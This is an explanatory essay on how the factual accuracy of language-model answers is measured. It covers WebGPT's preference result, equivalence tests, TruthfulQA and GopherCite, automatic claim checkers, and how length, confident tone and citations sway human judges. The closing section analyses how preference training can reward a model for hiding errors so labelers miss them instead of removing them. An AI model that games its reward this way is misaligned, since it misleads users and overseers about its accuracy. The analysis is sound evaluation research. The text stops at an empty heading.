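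*Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's Med-PaLM 2 on 1,066 questions of the kind that patients ask. Physicians wrote the human answers, and physicians compared them with the model's. They judged nine qualities separately, including agreement with medical consensus and likelihood of harm, instead of giving one overall preference. They favored the model on all but one, the presence of inaccurate or irrelevant information. A single preference rate would have hidden that exception, which matters especially for medical answers.

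OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes a study in which physicians wrote replies to conversations about health. The language model GPT-4.1 graded each reply against criteria that physicians had written for that conversation, with accuracy as one of several categories. The study produced scores rather than a preference rate, because nobody chose between two replies.

Physicians working without AI scored lower than the newer models. Other physicians could read several model responses first, and they improved on those from the September 2024 models but not on those from the April 2025 models. This is evidence that model responses had become hard to improve on by these criteria. It is weaker evidence that the models surpassed physicians in medical knowledge, because physicians do not normally write chat replies, and a brief, sound reply can lose points for leaving out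 items on a long list.

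## What "a similar level of factual accuracy" means and how it is tested

When OpenAI announced the 56% result, it added that the model's answers and the demonstrators' had a similar level of factual accuracy. Similar averages are not enough to show that accuracy played no part in the preference.

### The evidence for similar accuracy

WebGPT's labelers compared answers on factual accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. Nakano and colleagues plot these results in the chart that contains the 56% figure, but in the text they give no number for accuracy and say only that WebGPT did "about as well as" the demonstrators.

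Labelers judged whether claims were supported rather than whether they were true, so the accuracy result probably comes from their rating of which answer contained more unsupported information. If so, "similar accuracy" means that labelers found about as much unsupported information in the model's answers as in the demonstrators'. The model and the demonstrators used the same search engine, and if both relied on the same inaccurate page, labelers could have marked both answers as supported.

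The rating is also relative, so two sets of answers would tie whether each contained one false claim or five.

OpenAI claims similar accuracy only "on average" and only for questions like those the model was trained on, which came from ELI5. Nobody selected pairs of equally accurate answers, so the model's answer about crows could have been much more accurate than the demonstrator's, and its answer about car engines much less accurate, even if their average accuracy was the same.

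Labelers who overlook errors also make two sets of answers look closer in accuracy than they are. Suppose that in 100 pairs the demonstrator's answer is more accurate in 40, the model's is more accurate in 20, and the two are equal in 40. Perfect labelers would give the model an accuracy rate of 40%, counting ties as half. If labelers noticed only 44% of the differences, the rough estimate from the experiment with planted errors, and called everything else a tie, the model's rate would rise to 45.6%. It would then appear to be about 4 points below the 50% that indicates equal accuracy, instead of 10.

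Nakano and colleagues cite the similar factual accuracy of WebGPT's and the demonstrators' answers as one reason to believe that WebGPT hallucinates less than GPT-3. But the labelers who rated accuracy found subtle hallucinations hard to spot, so their ratings are weak evidence about subtle hallucinations.

### Why finding no difference does not show equality

In a hypothetical test with 100 comparisons and no ties, an accuracy rate of 52% would have a 95% interval from 42% to 62%. The interval includes 50%, so the difference is not statistically significant, but it also includes 60%, which would be a clear advantage for the model.

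Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that interpreting a non-significant result as "no difference" is one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. Such a result can mean that the difference is tiny or that the study was too small to detect it. Researchers can't prove that a difference is exactly zero, but they can test whether it is too small to matter.

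For this they choose a margin $m$, the smallest difference they would care about. In the usual procedure, known as two one-sided tests, they try to reject two hypotheses about the true rate $\theta$:

$$\theta \le 50\% - m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \theta \ge 50\% + m .$$

If they can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the two sides are equivalent within the margin. This amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. (It is 90% and not 95% because each test leaves out 5% at its own end.)

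With a margin of 5 points, the interval has to fit between 45% and 55%. For a rate of 52% from 100 comparisons, it runs from 44% to 60%, so the test does not show equivalence. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that a study can find a difference, equivalence, both or neither. Here, 100 comparisons are too few to establish either. If 3,000 comparisons gave the same 52%, they would establish both, since the model would be slightly more accurate but by less than the margin.

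Such tests need a lot of data. Adapting the approximation that Lakens gives, the number of comparisons needed is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta/2})^2\,(1-t)}{4m^2} ,$$

where $t$ is the share of ties. The numerator's first factor is about 8.56 for tests at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success when the two sides really are equal. This gives:

| Margin around 50% | Comparisons needed without ties | With 40% ties |
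|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 215 | 129 |
| 5 points | 857 | 514 |
| 3 points | 2,379 | 1,428 |

Halving the equivalence margin quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The data shared with Xu and colleagues might suggest that the largest WebGPT model had about 212 comparisons with demonstrators. If so, even a rate of exactly 50% would have had a 90% interval of 5.6 points each way without ties, too wide to show equivalence within 5 points. Nakano and colleagues stated no margin and reported no equivalence test, so their result is best read as a failure to find a large difference.

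Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, or they could widen it until the test succeeds. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this rule to claims that a compressed model is as good as the original. It also states in advance that failing to find a difference will not count as equivalence.

The width of the margin is a judgment about consequences, since a margin that is fine for questions about strawberries could be far too wide for questions about drug doses. For some drugs, regulators accept a generic version if the 90% interval for a ratio of measurements in the body lies between 0.80 and 1.25. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because this is smaller than the typical disagreement between labelers, and also reports results for 5 and 7 points. It compares ratings of the same passage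 under two conditions, which removes variation in how hard the passages are. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better guide use the smallest difference their study can reliably detect. This is practical, but it bases the margin on the study's budget rather than on the harm an error does.

An equivalence test also can't correct for labelers who miss errors. In the example above, a true deficit of 10 points looked like 4.4 points. With several thousand comparisons, the model would pass a test with a 5-point margin.

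### How the same 56% can arise in different ways

Suppose that the average accuracy really is equal. In 100 pairs, the two answers are equally accurate in 40, the model's is more accurate in 30 and the demonstrator's is more accurate in 30. The table gives the model's preference rate in each group under three assumptions about labelers:

| Group | Pairs | Labelers favor accuracy | Labelers ignore accuracy | Labelers lean toward the less accurate answer |
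|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally accurate | 40 | 65% | 56% | 62% |
| Model more accurate | 30 | 75% | 56% | 44% |
| Demonstrator more accurate | 30 | 25% | 56% | 60% |
| All pairs | 100 | 56% | 56% | 56% |

When labelers favor accuracy, the model wins 26 of the equally accurate pairs, 22.5 of those where it is more accurate and 7.5 of those where it is less accurate, for a total of 56. When they ignore accuracy, it wins 22.4, 16.8 and 16.8, which also add up to 56. The effect of accuracy is the difference between the two middle rows, which is 50 points, zero and minus 16 points in the three cases. This effect does not show in the total because the model is more accurate as often as it is less accurate.

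Nakano and colleagues' two averages, 56% for preference and about even for accuracy, fit all three columns. They would also fit if every pair were equally accurate, in which case the comparisons could not show how labelers respond to accuracy. So these averages don't show whether labelers ignored accuracy or took it into account.

Preference rates within each group would settle much of this, sometimes even in a small study. With 30 pairs in each of the two groups with unequal accuracy, a measured effect of 50 points has a 95% interval of about 28 to 72 points, which excludes zero. But an effect of minus 16 points would have an interval of about minus 41 to 9 points, so 100 pairs could not distinguish labelers who ignore accuracy from labelers who mildly favor the less accurate answer.

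If the same labelers sort the pairs by accuracy and state their preferences, they may rate an answer as more accurate because they like its clear style. Preference and accuracy would then appear related even if accuracy had no influence on preference. Having different people make the two judgments avoids this. Other differences between answers could still interfere, since an answer based on better sources may be both more accurate and easier to read. Using WebGPT's released comparisons for this test would require new judgments of the answers' accuracy.

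Researchers also cannot infer accuracy from overall preferences. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the AI judge's coverage scores agreed with near-experts' overall preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but with the same near-experts' coverage ratings on 58.3%. The researchers recommend asking people separately about each quality a study is meant to measure.

### When supported answers are false

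TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021, shows how far support and truth can diverge. Some people get its questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, wrong because of a false belief. Answers are rated on whether they are truthful, meaning they contain no falsehood, and whether they are informative, meaning they reduce the uncertainty that the question raises. "I have no comment" is truthful but not informative, so a model can score well on truthfulness by declining to answer. With one cautious prompt, GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions.

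The best WebGPT model's answers were truthful 75% of the time, and both truthful and informative 54% of the time, so about a fifth were truthful but uninformative. Some of these were empty answers, which counted as truthful but uninformative. Nakano and colleagues had cut the answers down to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed any unfinished sentence, which accidentally left about 3% of the WebGPT models' answers empty.

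All the WebGPT models did better than all the GPT-3 models on both TruthfulQA measures, but worse than people. OpenAI attributes the gap with people partly to unreliable sources. In one failure that Nakano and colleagues present, WebGPT was asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, and it began by affirming that the power of thought can make a wish come true. They suspect that such failures occur because TruthfulQA's questions differ from the ELI5 questions used in training. WebGPT's accuracy was therefore similar to people's on ELI5 but lower than theirs on questions designed to mislead.

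The results for GopherCite are more striking, because Menick and colleagues had people judge the same answers in two ways. One set of ratings was the usual one, for support and plausibility. For the other, labelers saw the answer without its quotation, next to TruthfulQA's own lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was truthful and informative. The table includes Gopher, the underlying language model, which answered without searching:

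| Percentage of answers | Gopher | GopherCite (best-of-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | – | 59.3 |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2 | 22.2 |
| Truthful | 31.0 | 22.4 |
| Informative | 82.2 | 96.9 |

Only 22.4% of GopherCite's answers were truthful, so at least 36.9% of all its answers were supported and plausible but false. That is more than three in five of the answers that passed GopherCite's own test. GopherCite answered more of the questions informatively than Gopher did, but it was truthful less often.

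Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a Wikipedia passage about the company's slogan, "it gives you wings". Labelers marked the answer as plausible and supported. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine, but the first is about an advertising slogan and the second describes a fictional world.

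Labelers' comments suggest that they knew the claims in these answers weren't literally true but marked them as supported anyway, which broke GopherCite's rules. Menick and colleagues had not covered such cases in the training data, and they think more attention to them would narrow the gap.

They also see a problem that better instructions would not solve. GopherCite has to support every answer with a quotation, and hardly anyone writes that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. It would therefore have nothing to quote for the true answer, though it could quote a slogan for the false one. The format works when someone has debunked the misconception. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, GopherCite answered "all of it" and quoted an article that refutes the 10% myth.

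These percentages do not apply to ordinary questions, because TruthfulQA's questions were chosen to invite false answers. WebGPT's 54% and GopherCite's 22.2% also can't be compared fairly. GopherCite always gave a direct answer, whereas some of WebGPT's demonstrations had taught it to dodge questions, and the two research teams used different labelers and procedures.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

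Researchers now often measure accuracy without asking people to compare answers. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the standard procedure: one language model splits each sentence into separate claims, a search component looks up evidence for each claim, and another model decides whether the evidence supports it. The procedure then combines the verdicts into a score for the whole answer.

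Each claim has to follow from the original sentence and make sense on its own. For example, an answer about the Leaning Tower might include the sentence "It has eight stories and stands in Pisa". A good splitter turns this into "The Leaning Tower of Pisa has eight stories" and "The Leaning Tower of Pisa stands in Pisa". If the claims kept the pronoun, they wouldn't tell the search component which building to look up.

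*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) traces how these methods developed. FActScore, from 2023, checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia and reported the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. An answer can do well on this measure by making very few claims. SAFE, from 2024, searches the web with Google and adds a measure of how much the answer covers. If an answer makes $C$ claims and $S$ of them are supported, then

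$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{recall} = \min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that researchers consider enough. With $K = 10$, an answer with four claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. One with ten claims, nine of them supported, scores 90% on both. VeriScore, also from 2024, skips statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions. VeriFact, a 2025 successor, compares the answer with a prepared list of facts that it should contain, instead of merely counting its supported claims.

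Style should not affect these scores, whereas it can affect a preference rate. They also measure accuracy in absolute terms, which WebGPT's relative rating could not. But "supported" here still means supported by whatever the search finds, so a checker that relies too readily on Wikipedia's page on Red Bull could repeat GopherCite's mistake.

### Errors in splitting and counting claims

The way a model splits a sentence into claims can change the accuracy score. For example, an answer might state that the Leaning Tower of Pisa is a marble bell tower with nine stories, where only the number of stories is wrong. The sentence is 50% accurate if "marble bell tower" counts as one claim, and 67% accurate if "marble" and "bell tower" count as two. *DecMetrics* (2025) discusses this problem and a less obvious one, in which the splitter corrects an error as it rewrites the sentence. If an answer gives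 the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty and the splitter replaces it with the right one, the checker will approve a claim that the answer never made.

Recent checks suggest that such mistakes are fairly rare. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found that 409 were faithful to the answer. Thirteen of the 410 were correct but unclear without their context, and the extraction had missed three claims. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking veterinary answers, had problems with 11 of 120 text segments. Most of the problems were minor, and correcting them changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120 segments.

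Agreement statistics can make splitting text into claims look less reliable than it is. In *TriQua* (2026), two AI judges decided whether claims extracted from biographies followed from the original text. For VeriScore's claims, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.26, even though both judges accepted over 99% of the extracted claims. When almost every verdict is the same, the agreement expected by chance is very high, so a few disagreements can make kappa low.

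Deciding which statements to check causes more disagreement. For *VISTA* (2025), labelers re-examined conversations from existing datasets and disagreed with the original labels in 26.4% of turns. In 86.7% of these cases, they judged that the turn could not be verified, while the original dataset treated it as verifiable. Two methods can therefore score the same answer differently even when their verdicts on individual facts don't conflict.

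Another weakness is that every claim counts equally, which *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* tries to fix. An answer that names the wrong president of South Africa and adds nine true statements about the country has a precision of 90%, but a reader who only wanted the name would be better off with just the correct name.

### Errors in checking claims

Even after the claims are separated, a checker can misjudge them. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic measures of factuality on 11 datasets. The measures were inconsistent with each other and often misjudged how accurate a system was overall. They were also biased against text that paraphrased its source heavily or drew on distant parts of it. In a comparison like WebGPT's, this bias could lead an automatic measure to rate the model's near-copy of a web page about bad words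 as more accurate than a demonstrator's answer that put the same facts in new words.

Checkers also perform poorly on difficult claims. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 621 claims from 15 research reports written by AI systems. SAFE judged 55.9% of the claims correctly and VeriScore 52.5%. By the dataset's counts, roughly 60% of the claims were supported, so a checker that approved every claim would have done slightly better than either.

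SAFE mostly erred by rejecting supported claims. It recognized only 40.6% of them, because it relies on short search snippets and tends to reject a claim when no snippet confirms it. Its error rates suggest that it would have rated about a third of the claims as supported, when the true share was nearly twice that. General research agents, which read more widely, made the opposite mistake. One recognized 98.9% of the supported claims but also approved many unsupported ones, because it accepted sources that were merely on the same topic.

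Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about details. It judged 83.4% of the claims correctly with the language model GPT-4.1, which the other checkers also used, and 87.2% with the newer GPT-5. It costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, whereas the snippet-based checkers cost almost nothing. Part of its lead may come from the test's correct labels, which experts had revised after reading verdicts from three earlier agents, two of them versions of DeepFact-Eval. On two older datasets, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. The researchers then reviewed the disagreements and raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%.

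SAFE and VeriScore were designed for simpler facts, so they should do better on typical ELI5 answers than on research reports. Still, anyone who uses an automatic checker to compare a model with people should first test it on the same kind of claims, written in both the model's style and people's.

### How reliable experts are as checkers

People usually supply the labels for such tests, and even specialists make many mistakes on hard claims. Huang and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists reports on questions the specialists had posed themselves, in fields where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. A quarter of the claims the specialists checked were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. Four in five of these test claims contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that went beyond the evidence, and the rest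 were supported.

The experts judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Most of the claims were false, so rejecting them all would have been correct more than 80% of the time, and the experts must have accepted many false ones. The 60.8% figure does not apply to ordinary claims, which are true far more often, but it does show that knowing a field is not enough to catch a subtle error in a long report.

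Experts did much better when they had an argument to assess. In the next stage, an AI agent gave a verdict on each claim and presented its evidence wherever it disagreed with the expert. The expert then decided which side had the stronger case. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after one round and to 90.9% after three rounds with increasingly capable agents. In the first round, experts corrected their mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a correct verdict, while a wrong verdict misled them on 2.8%.

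This kind of checking is slow. Huang and colleagues' full set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, checking 212 pairs of answers with six claims in each answer would take over 1,000 hours. ELI5 claims are easier and would take less time to check, but WebGPT's labelers could compare the same 212 pairs in about 35 hours.

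## What preferences respond to besides accuracy

Language models that are about equally good at finding facts can differ greatly in how often people prefer their answers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with web search on 500 short factual questions, and all ten got between 89% and 93% of them right. When the same models answered questions from the public, their average win rates ranged from 29% to 67%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won 66.7% of the time with an accuracy of 90.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini won 29.3% of the time with an accuracy of 91.2%. The gap was just as wide on questions that asked only for facts or a summary of facts. Skill at finding single facts can't explain such different win rates, but the models may still have differed in how many errors they made in a full paragraph, which short questions don't measure.

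The votes came from a public website, also called Search Arena, which 11,650 people in 136 countries used during seven weeks in spring 2025. They saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, with citations they could click, and cast about 12,000 votes. The users asked their own questions, so they knew what they wanted to find out, which a paid labeler often has to guess. Three experts who judged 100 of the same pairs agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

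### Estimating the effect of one feature

To estimate how much a feature such as length matters, researchers add it to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\bigl(s_A - s_B + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots\bigr) .$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the overall strengths of the models that wrote the two answers, and each $z$ is the standardized difference between the answers in one feature. Fitting the formula to the votes gives the coefficients $\beta$. The formula includes the strengths because better models may also write longer answers. Without them, the coefficient for length would also include the effect of everything else those models do well.

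Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.334 for length. If two models are equally strong and one answer is one unit longer on the standardized scale, the formula predicts that users will prefer the longer answer 58% of the time.

One can also use the coefficient to adjust a preference rate. Suppose a system wins 60% of comparisons, a lead of 0.41 points, and its answers are one unit longer on average. Subtracting 0.33 for length leaves 0.07 points, or an adjusted rate of 52%. When Miroyan and colleagues adjusted for length, number of citations and type of source together, the models' scores moved closer together, especially among models from the same company.

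### Length

In 2020, OpenAI used human feedback to train models to summarize Reddit posts, and labelers compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. The labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and training lengthened the models' summaries to the maximum allowed. Labelers preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries 70% of the time, but this fell to 65% when OpenAI controlled for length.

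In the Bradley-Terry model, this is a drop from 0.85 to 0.62 points, so length accounted for about a quarter of the lead. The 0.23-point drop is almost as large as WebGPT's whole lead over its demonstrators, which was 0.24 points (the 56% result). If WebGPT's answers had a similar advantage in length, it could have produced nearly all of that lead.

OpenAI did not treat the labelers' preference for longer summaries as a mistake, because a longer summary usually covers more of the post, and how much it should cover depends on its purpose. The votes in Search Arena fit this view. Longer answers did better on every kind of question, but the coefficient was only 0.156 for factual lookups, a preference rate of 54% instead of 58%. Someone who asks when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa* needs only a date, not the several paragraphs that could be useful for the pros and cons of nuclear energy.

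### Confident tone

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects how many errors labelers notice. Five language models wrote 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. The models wrote some texts under a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and unsure or authoritative and persuasive, and others under a hidden instruction to use either simple words or complex, technical language. One group of labelers marked errors, another rated overall quality, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. The researchers also checked about 300 of the texts for factual errors themselves.

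The table gives the percentage of texts with a factual error, leaving out texts in which the model refused the request:

| Style | According to labelers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Assertive | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| Simple | 5.1 | 25.0 |
| Complex | 4.4 | 18.6 |

Labelers reported errors three times as often in cautious texts as in assertive ones, although the researchers found only half as many errors in the cautious texts. Even if every reported error was real, labelers caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive texts, compared with 57% in cautious ones. The complexity of the texts made little difference to how often labelers reported errors.

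The researchers presumably checked about 60 texts in each style, so their figures are rough, and the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. The labelers' shortfall relative to the researchers matters more. It was 5 points on cautious texts and 22 on assertive ones. That 17-point difference is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

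The instructions to write cautiously or assertively changed the content as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model wrote in the cautious style that it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. In the assertive style, it gave a recipe. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter and contain fewer claims that could be wrong. A cleaner experiment would take one text and change only the phrases that express confidence.

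The labelers were allowed to look facts up, but their pay suggests that they spent less than three minutes checking each pair of texts for seven kinds of error. WebGPT's labelers took about ten minutes and had references, so tone probably affected them less.

Labelers also rated assertive texts higher overall. The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68, though this may be because good answers come across as more assertive. If a confident tone does hide errors, it can raise the preference rate in a result like WebGPT's and make the answers look as accurate as more cautious ones with fewer errors.

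Asking labelers about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve this problem. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in texts that a model had written for a different request. Labelers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor overall impression seems to have made them judge the facts more harshly.

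### Citations in Search Arena

Users of Search Arena preferred answers with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209, which corresponds to users preferring an answer with one more unit of citations 55% of the time.

To test whether the quality of citations affected preferences, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims. For each claim with a citation, the model judged whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and the number of irrelevant ones 0.273. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

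Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The two coefficients are nearly equal, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. With 800 votes, each coefficient would have a standard error of at least 0.07 if one unit is one standard deviation, so supporting citations could have a noticeably larger effect than irrelevant ones. The language model also had no category for pages that were on the right topic but did not quite support the claim. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were to such pages, which a user could reasonably find helpful. Answers that make more claims tend to have more citations of every kind, so both coefficients may partly reflect how much an answer covers.

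In a small experiment, the website randomly showed citations in either a standard format or the format of the company that made the model. The format made no significant difference to users' votes. Because it was assigned at random, this result is better evidence of cause and effect than any of the coefficients, but the experiment did not test the number or quality of citations.

### Citations in judgments by researchers

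Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found the opposite effect for the number of citations. They analyzed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a platform where 102 researchers compared models' answers to questions about the scientific literature. They used a form of the same regression that lets the effects vary between models, subjects and types of question. The table shows how much a difference of one standard deviation in each feature changed an answer's chance of winning:

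| Feature | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | −3.5 | −5.3 to −1.8 |
| Diversity of cited sources | +1.8 | +0.1 to +3.5 |
| Age of cited sources | +0.7 | −0.3 to +1.7 |
| Length | −1.2 | −3.4 to +1.0 |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 | +1.0 to +7.4 |

The researchers preferred answers with content that the other answer lacked, but showed no clear preference for length itself. The effect of diversity was only just significant.

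To understand the negative effect of citations, one has to look at how Hou and colleagues define diversity. If a share $p_i$ of an answer's citations goes to source $i$, its diversity is

$$D = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

An answer that cites four papers once each has a diversity of 2, and citing each paper twice doubles the number of citations without changing the diversity. The regression estimates the effect of more citations with diversity held constant, and the simplest way to add citations without changing diversity is to cite the same papers again. The result therefore suggests that researchers dislike repeated citations, which clutter the text, but not that they dislike more sources. An answer that cites eight different papers once each has a diversity of 3, and the regression would predict a preference for it over the four-paper answer if the increase in diversity, measured in standard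 deviations, were about twice the increase in citations.

### Why the two studies disagree

Miroyan and colleagues did not separate new sources from repeated ones. New sources could explain their positive coefficient, and repeated sources could explain the negative effect in SciArena, in which case the two studies would not contradict each other.

The two studies also controlled for different things. Hou and colleagues estimated all five effects together, while Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the effects of length and number of citations in separate regressions. Longer answers have room for more citations, so some of the 0.209 may be an effect of length.

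The models also got their sources differently. In SciArena, both models wrote from the same retrieved papers. In Search Arena, each model did its own search, so an answer with more citations may have come from a more thorough search. Perplexity's Sonar Pro won 63.9% of the time when set to retrieve more material and 57.6% at its default setting. Users may have preferred the better-researched content rather than the citations themselves.

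Both groups could open the sources, so access doesn't easily explain the disagreement. But researchers can often judge a reference to a paper in their field without opening it, whereas members of the public who don't click can judge only by the presence of a citation. The questions also differed. Only 19% of those in Search Arena were factual lookups, and citations there had the largest effect for questions that asked for analysis and no significant effect for requests for practical guidance. Both datasets are public, so running the same regression on each would show how much of the disagreement comes from the method.

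Hou and colleagues repeated their analysis on 169 comparisons from the ResearchQA dataset, made by people with or working towards doctorates. Diversity again had a positive effect (11.7 points) and the number of citations a negative one (6.5 points). These experts also penalized answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, by 10.1 points, so they reacted to at least one visible fault. Length had an effect of 21.4 points, unlike in SciArena. But all 169 pairs compared the same two models, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model's answers were longer and also better for other reasons, the regression would attribute the preference for them to length.

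On SciArena's pairs, AI judges' preferences differed from the researchers'. Three general-purpose models favored longer answers by 9 to 11 points per standard deviation of length, while the researchers had no clear preference about length. A fourth model, trained to judge answers, didn't favor longer ones but penalized additional citations by 12.8 points. Developers who replace human labelers with AI judges may therefore change which features of an answer are rewarded.

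### What adjustment can and cannot do

Except for the effect of citation format, which was randomized, these regression results are correlations, as both research teams emphasize. Suppose labelers care about completeness but not length. Complete answers tend to be longer, so a regression that includes only length will still show a preference for longer answers. Adjusting for length would then remove part of the advantage that better answers get from being complete.

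Adding completeness to the regression helps only if the researchers can measure it well. Let $\beta$ be the true effect of completeness, $\rho$ its correlation with length, and $\lambda$ the share of the variation in the completeness scores that reflects real differences. In an ordinary linear regression, length then gets the coefficient

$$\beta\,\frac{\rho\,(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\rho^2} ,$$

even though it has no effect at all. With a correlation of 0.6, this is zero if the scores are perfect, and 0.6 times $\beta$ if they are pure noise. If half of the variation is noise, it is still 0.37 times $\beta$. The regressions for preferences aren't linear, but the same problem affects them.

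Accuracy is hard to control for because it is hard to measure. To show that people prefer longer or more confident answers at equal accuracy, researchers need a reliable accuracy score for every answer. If the scores are poor, the coefficients of features that correlate with accuracy can reflect a preference for accuracy itself.

Adjustment is still useful for checking how robust a result is. If a lead remains after adjustment for length, as most of the lead in OpenAI's summarization work did, length alone can't explain it. If the lead disappears, length may have caused it, or the answers may have been longer because they contained more useful information. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to deliberately change one feature, for example by padding an answer without adding information.

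### Qualities that deserve to win

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) covers more features than the other studies. It collects 1.3 million preferences between answers to long-form questions, mostly from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where it counts an answer as preferred if it had a higher score than an answer posted earlier. For a sample of 5,074 pairs, it uses automatic tools to rate each answer on nine qualities, then fits a regression to the differences.

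In a regression predicting the preferred answer, coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41), conciseness (0.17) and the use of examples (0.12). Factuality had a weight of only 0.05. The regression was correct 68% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o was when it read the answers.

People may care more about facts than the small weight for factuality suggests. The two answers in a pair may often have been about equally accurate, and voters can only respond to errors they notice. Jahan and colleagues also measured factuality unreliably, using VeriScore with a small language model. In Huang and colleagues' test, VeriScore judged little more than half of the difficult claims correctly, and random errors in a score shrink its weight. Language models rated coherence and completeness, and their ratings may depend on the same qualities that human readers prefer, which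 would raise the weights of those two measures.

Relevance even had a negative weight, −0.31, which taken literally would mean that people prefer answers that stray from the question. Jahan and colleagues suggest that very detailed answers scored well on relevance but put readers off. Relevance may also overlap so much with coherence and completeness that its weight means little once the regression holds those constant.

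Coherence and completeness are reasonable grounds for preferring an answer. People on ELI5 ask for explanations, and an accurate account of a car engine doesn't help them much if they can't follow it. An answer can also contain no false statements and still leave out half of what they asked. Hosking and colleagues found that labelers preferred longer texts only until repetition became a problem. They compare this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

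Some apparent biases may also be preferences for accuracy. In Search Arena, answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse (a coefficient of −0.071), even though many people would trust it more than a blog. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that Wikipedia was often too general or updated too slowly for the question. In one case, the user asked about sports news, and the winning answer cited a news outlet with more recent information.

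A useful test of a preference is whether the person would keep it after learning all the relevant facts. Someone who likes an answer because it is clear or complete would probably still like it after checking every claim. But someone who trusted an answer for its citations would probably change their mind on learning that the cited pages were unrelated to the claims, as would someone who learned that a confident tone had hidden a mistake. A preference for a longer answer may or may not last, depending on whether the extra sentences contain anything the person wanted to know.

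Human preferences are harder to use for judging whether an answer suits its reader, because that depends on who the reader is. Users of Search Arena could say whether an answer suited them. WebGPT's labelers had to imagine what would be useful to a stranger on Reddit, so their choices may reflect how they like things explained more than what the asker needed.

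## Whether training on preferences makes answers truer or only more convincing

Labelers notice some false claims and miss others. A model trained on their preferences can therefore earn a higher reward either by making fewer false claims or by making its false claims harder to notice.

Suppose an answer contains $e$ false claims on average, a labeler notices each one with probability $q$, and each one the labeler notices costs the answer $c$ points. The expected penalty is

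$$c\,q\,e .$$

Halving $e$ and halving $q$ reduce this penalty equally, but they have opposite effects on how many false claims readers overlook. If each answer contains two false claims and a labeler notices 44% of them, the rough estimate from the experiment with planted errors, an equally observant reader overlooks an average of 1.12 per answer. This drops to 0.56 if training halves the number of errors, but rises to 1.56 if training halves the chance of noticing them.

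Which effect is larger has to be measured, and probably depends on the model and the labelers. A model can remove its errors only if it can find the right answer; otherwise it can only present them better. Even when it can remove an error, doing so adds only $c\,q$ points, which is very little if labelers rarely notice that kind of error.

Errors that people miss are harder for developers to discover than overoptimization. New comparisons reveal overoptimization because people like a policy's answers less when it exploits a quirk of the reward model. But if the policy exploits a weakness that people share, they like its answers more, and new comparisons appear to show progress.

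### InstructGPT's gains

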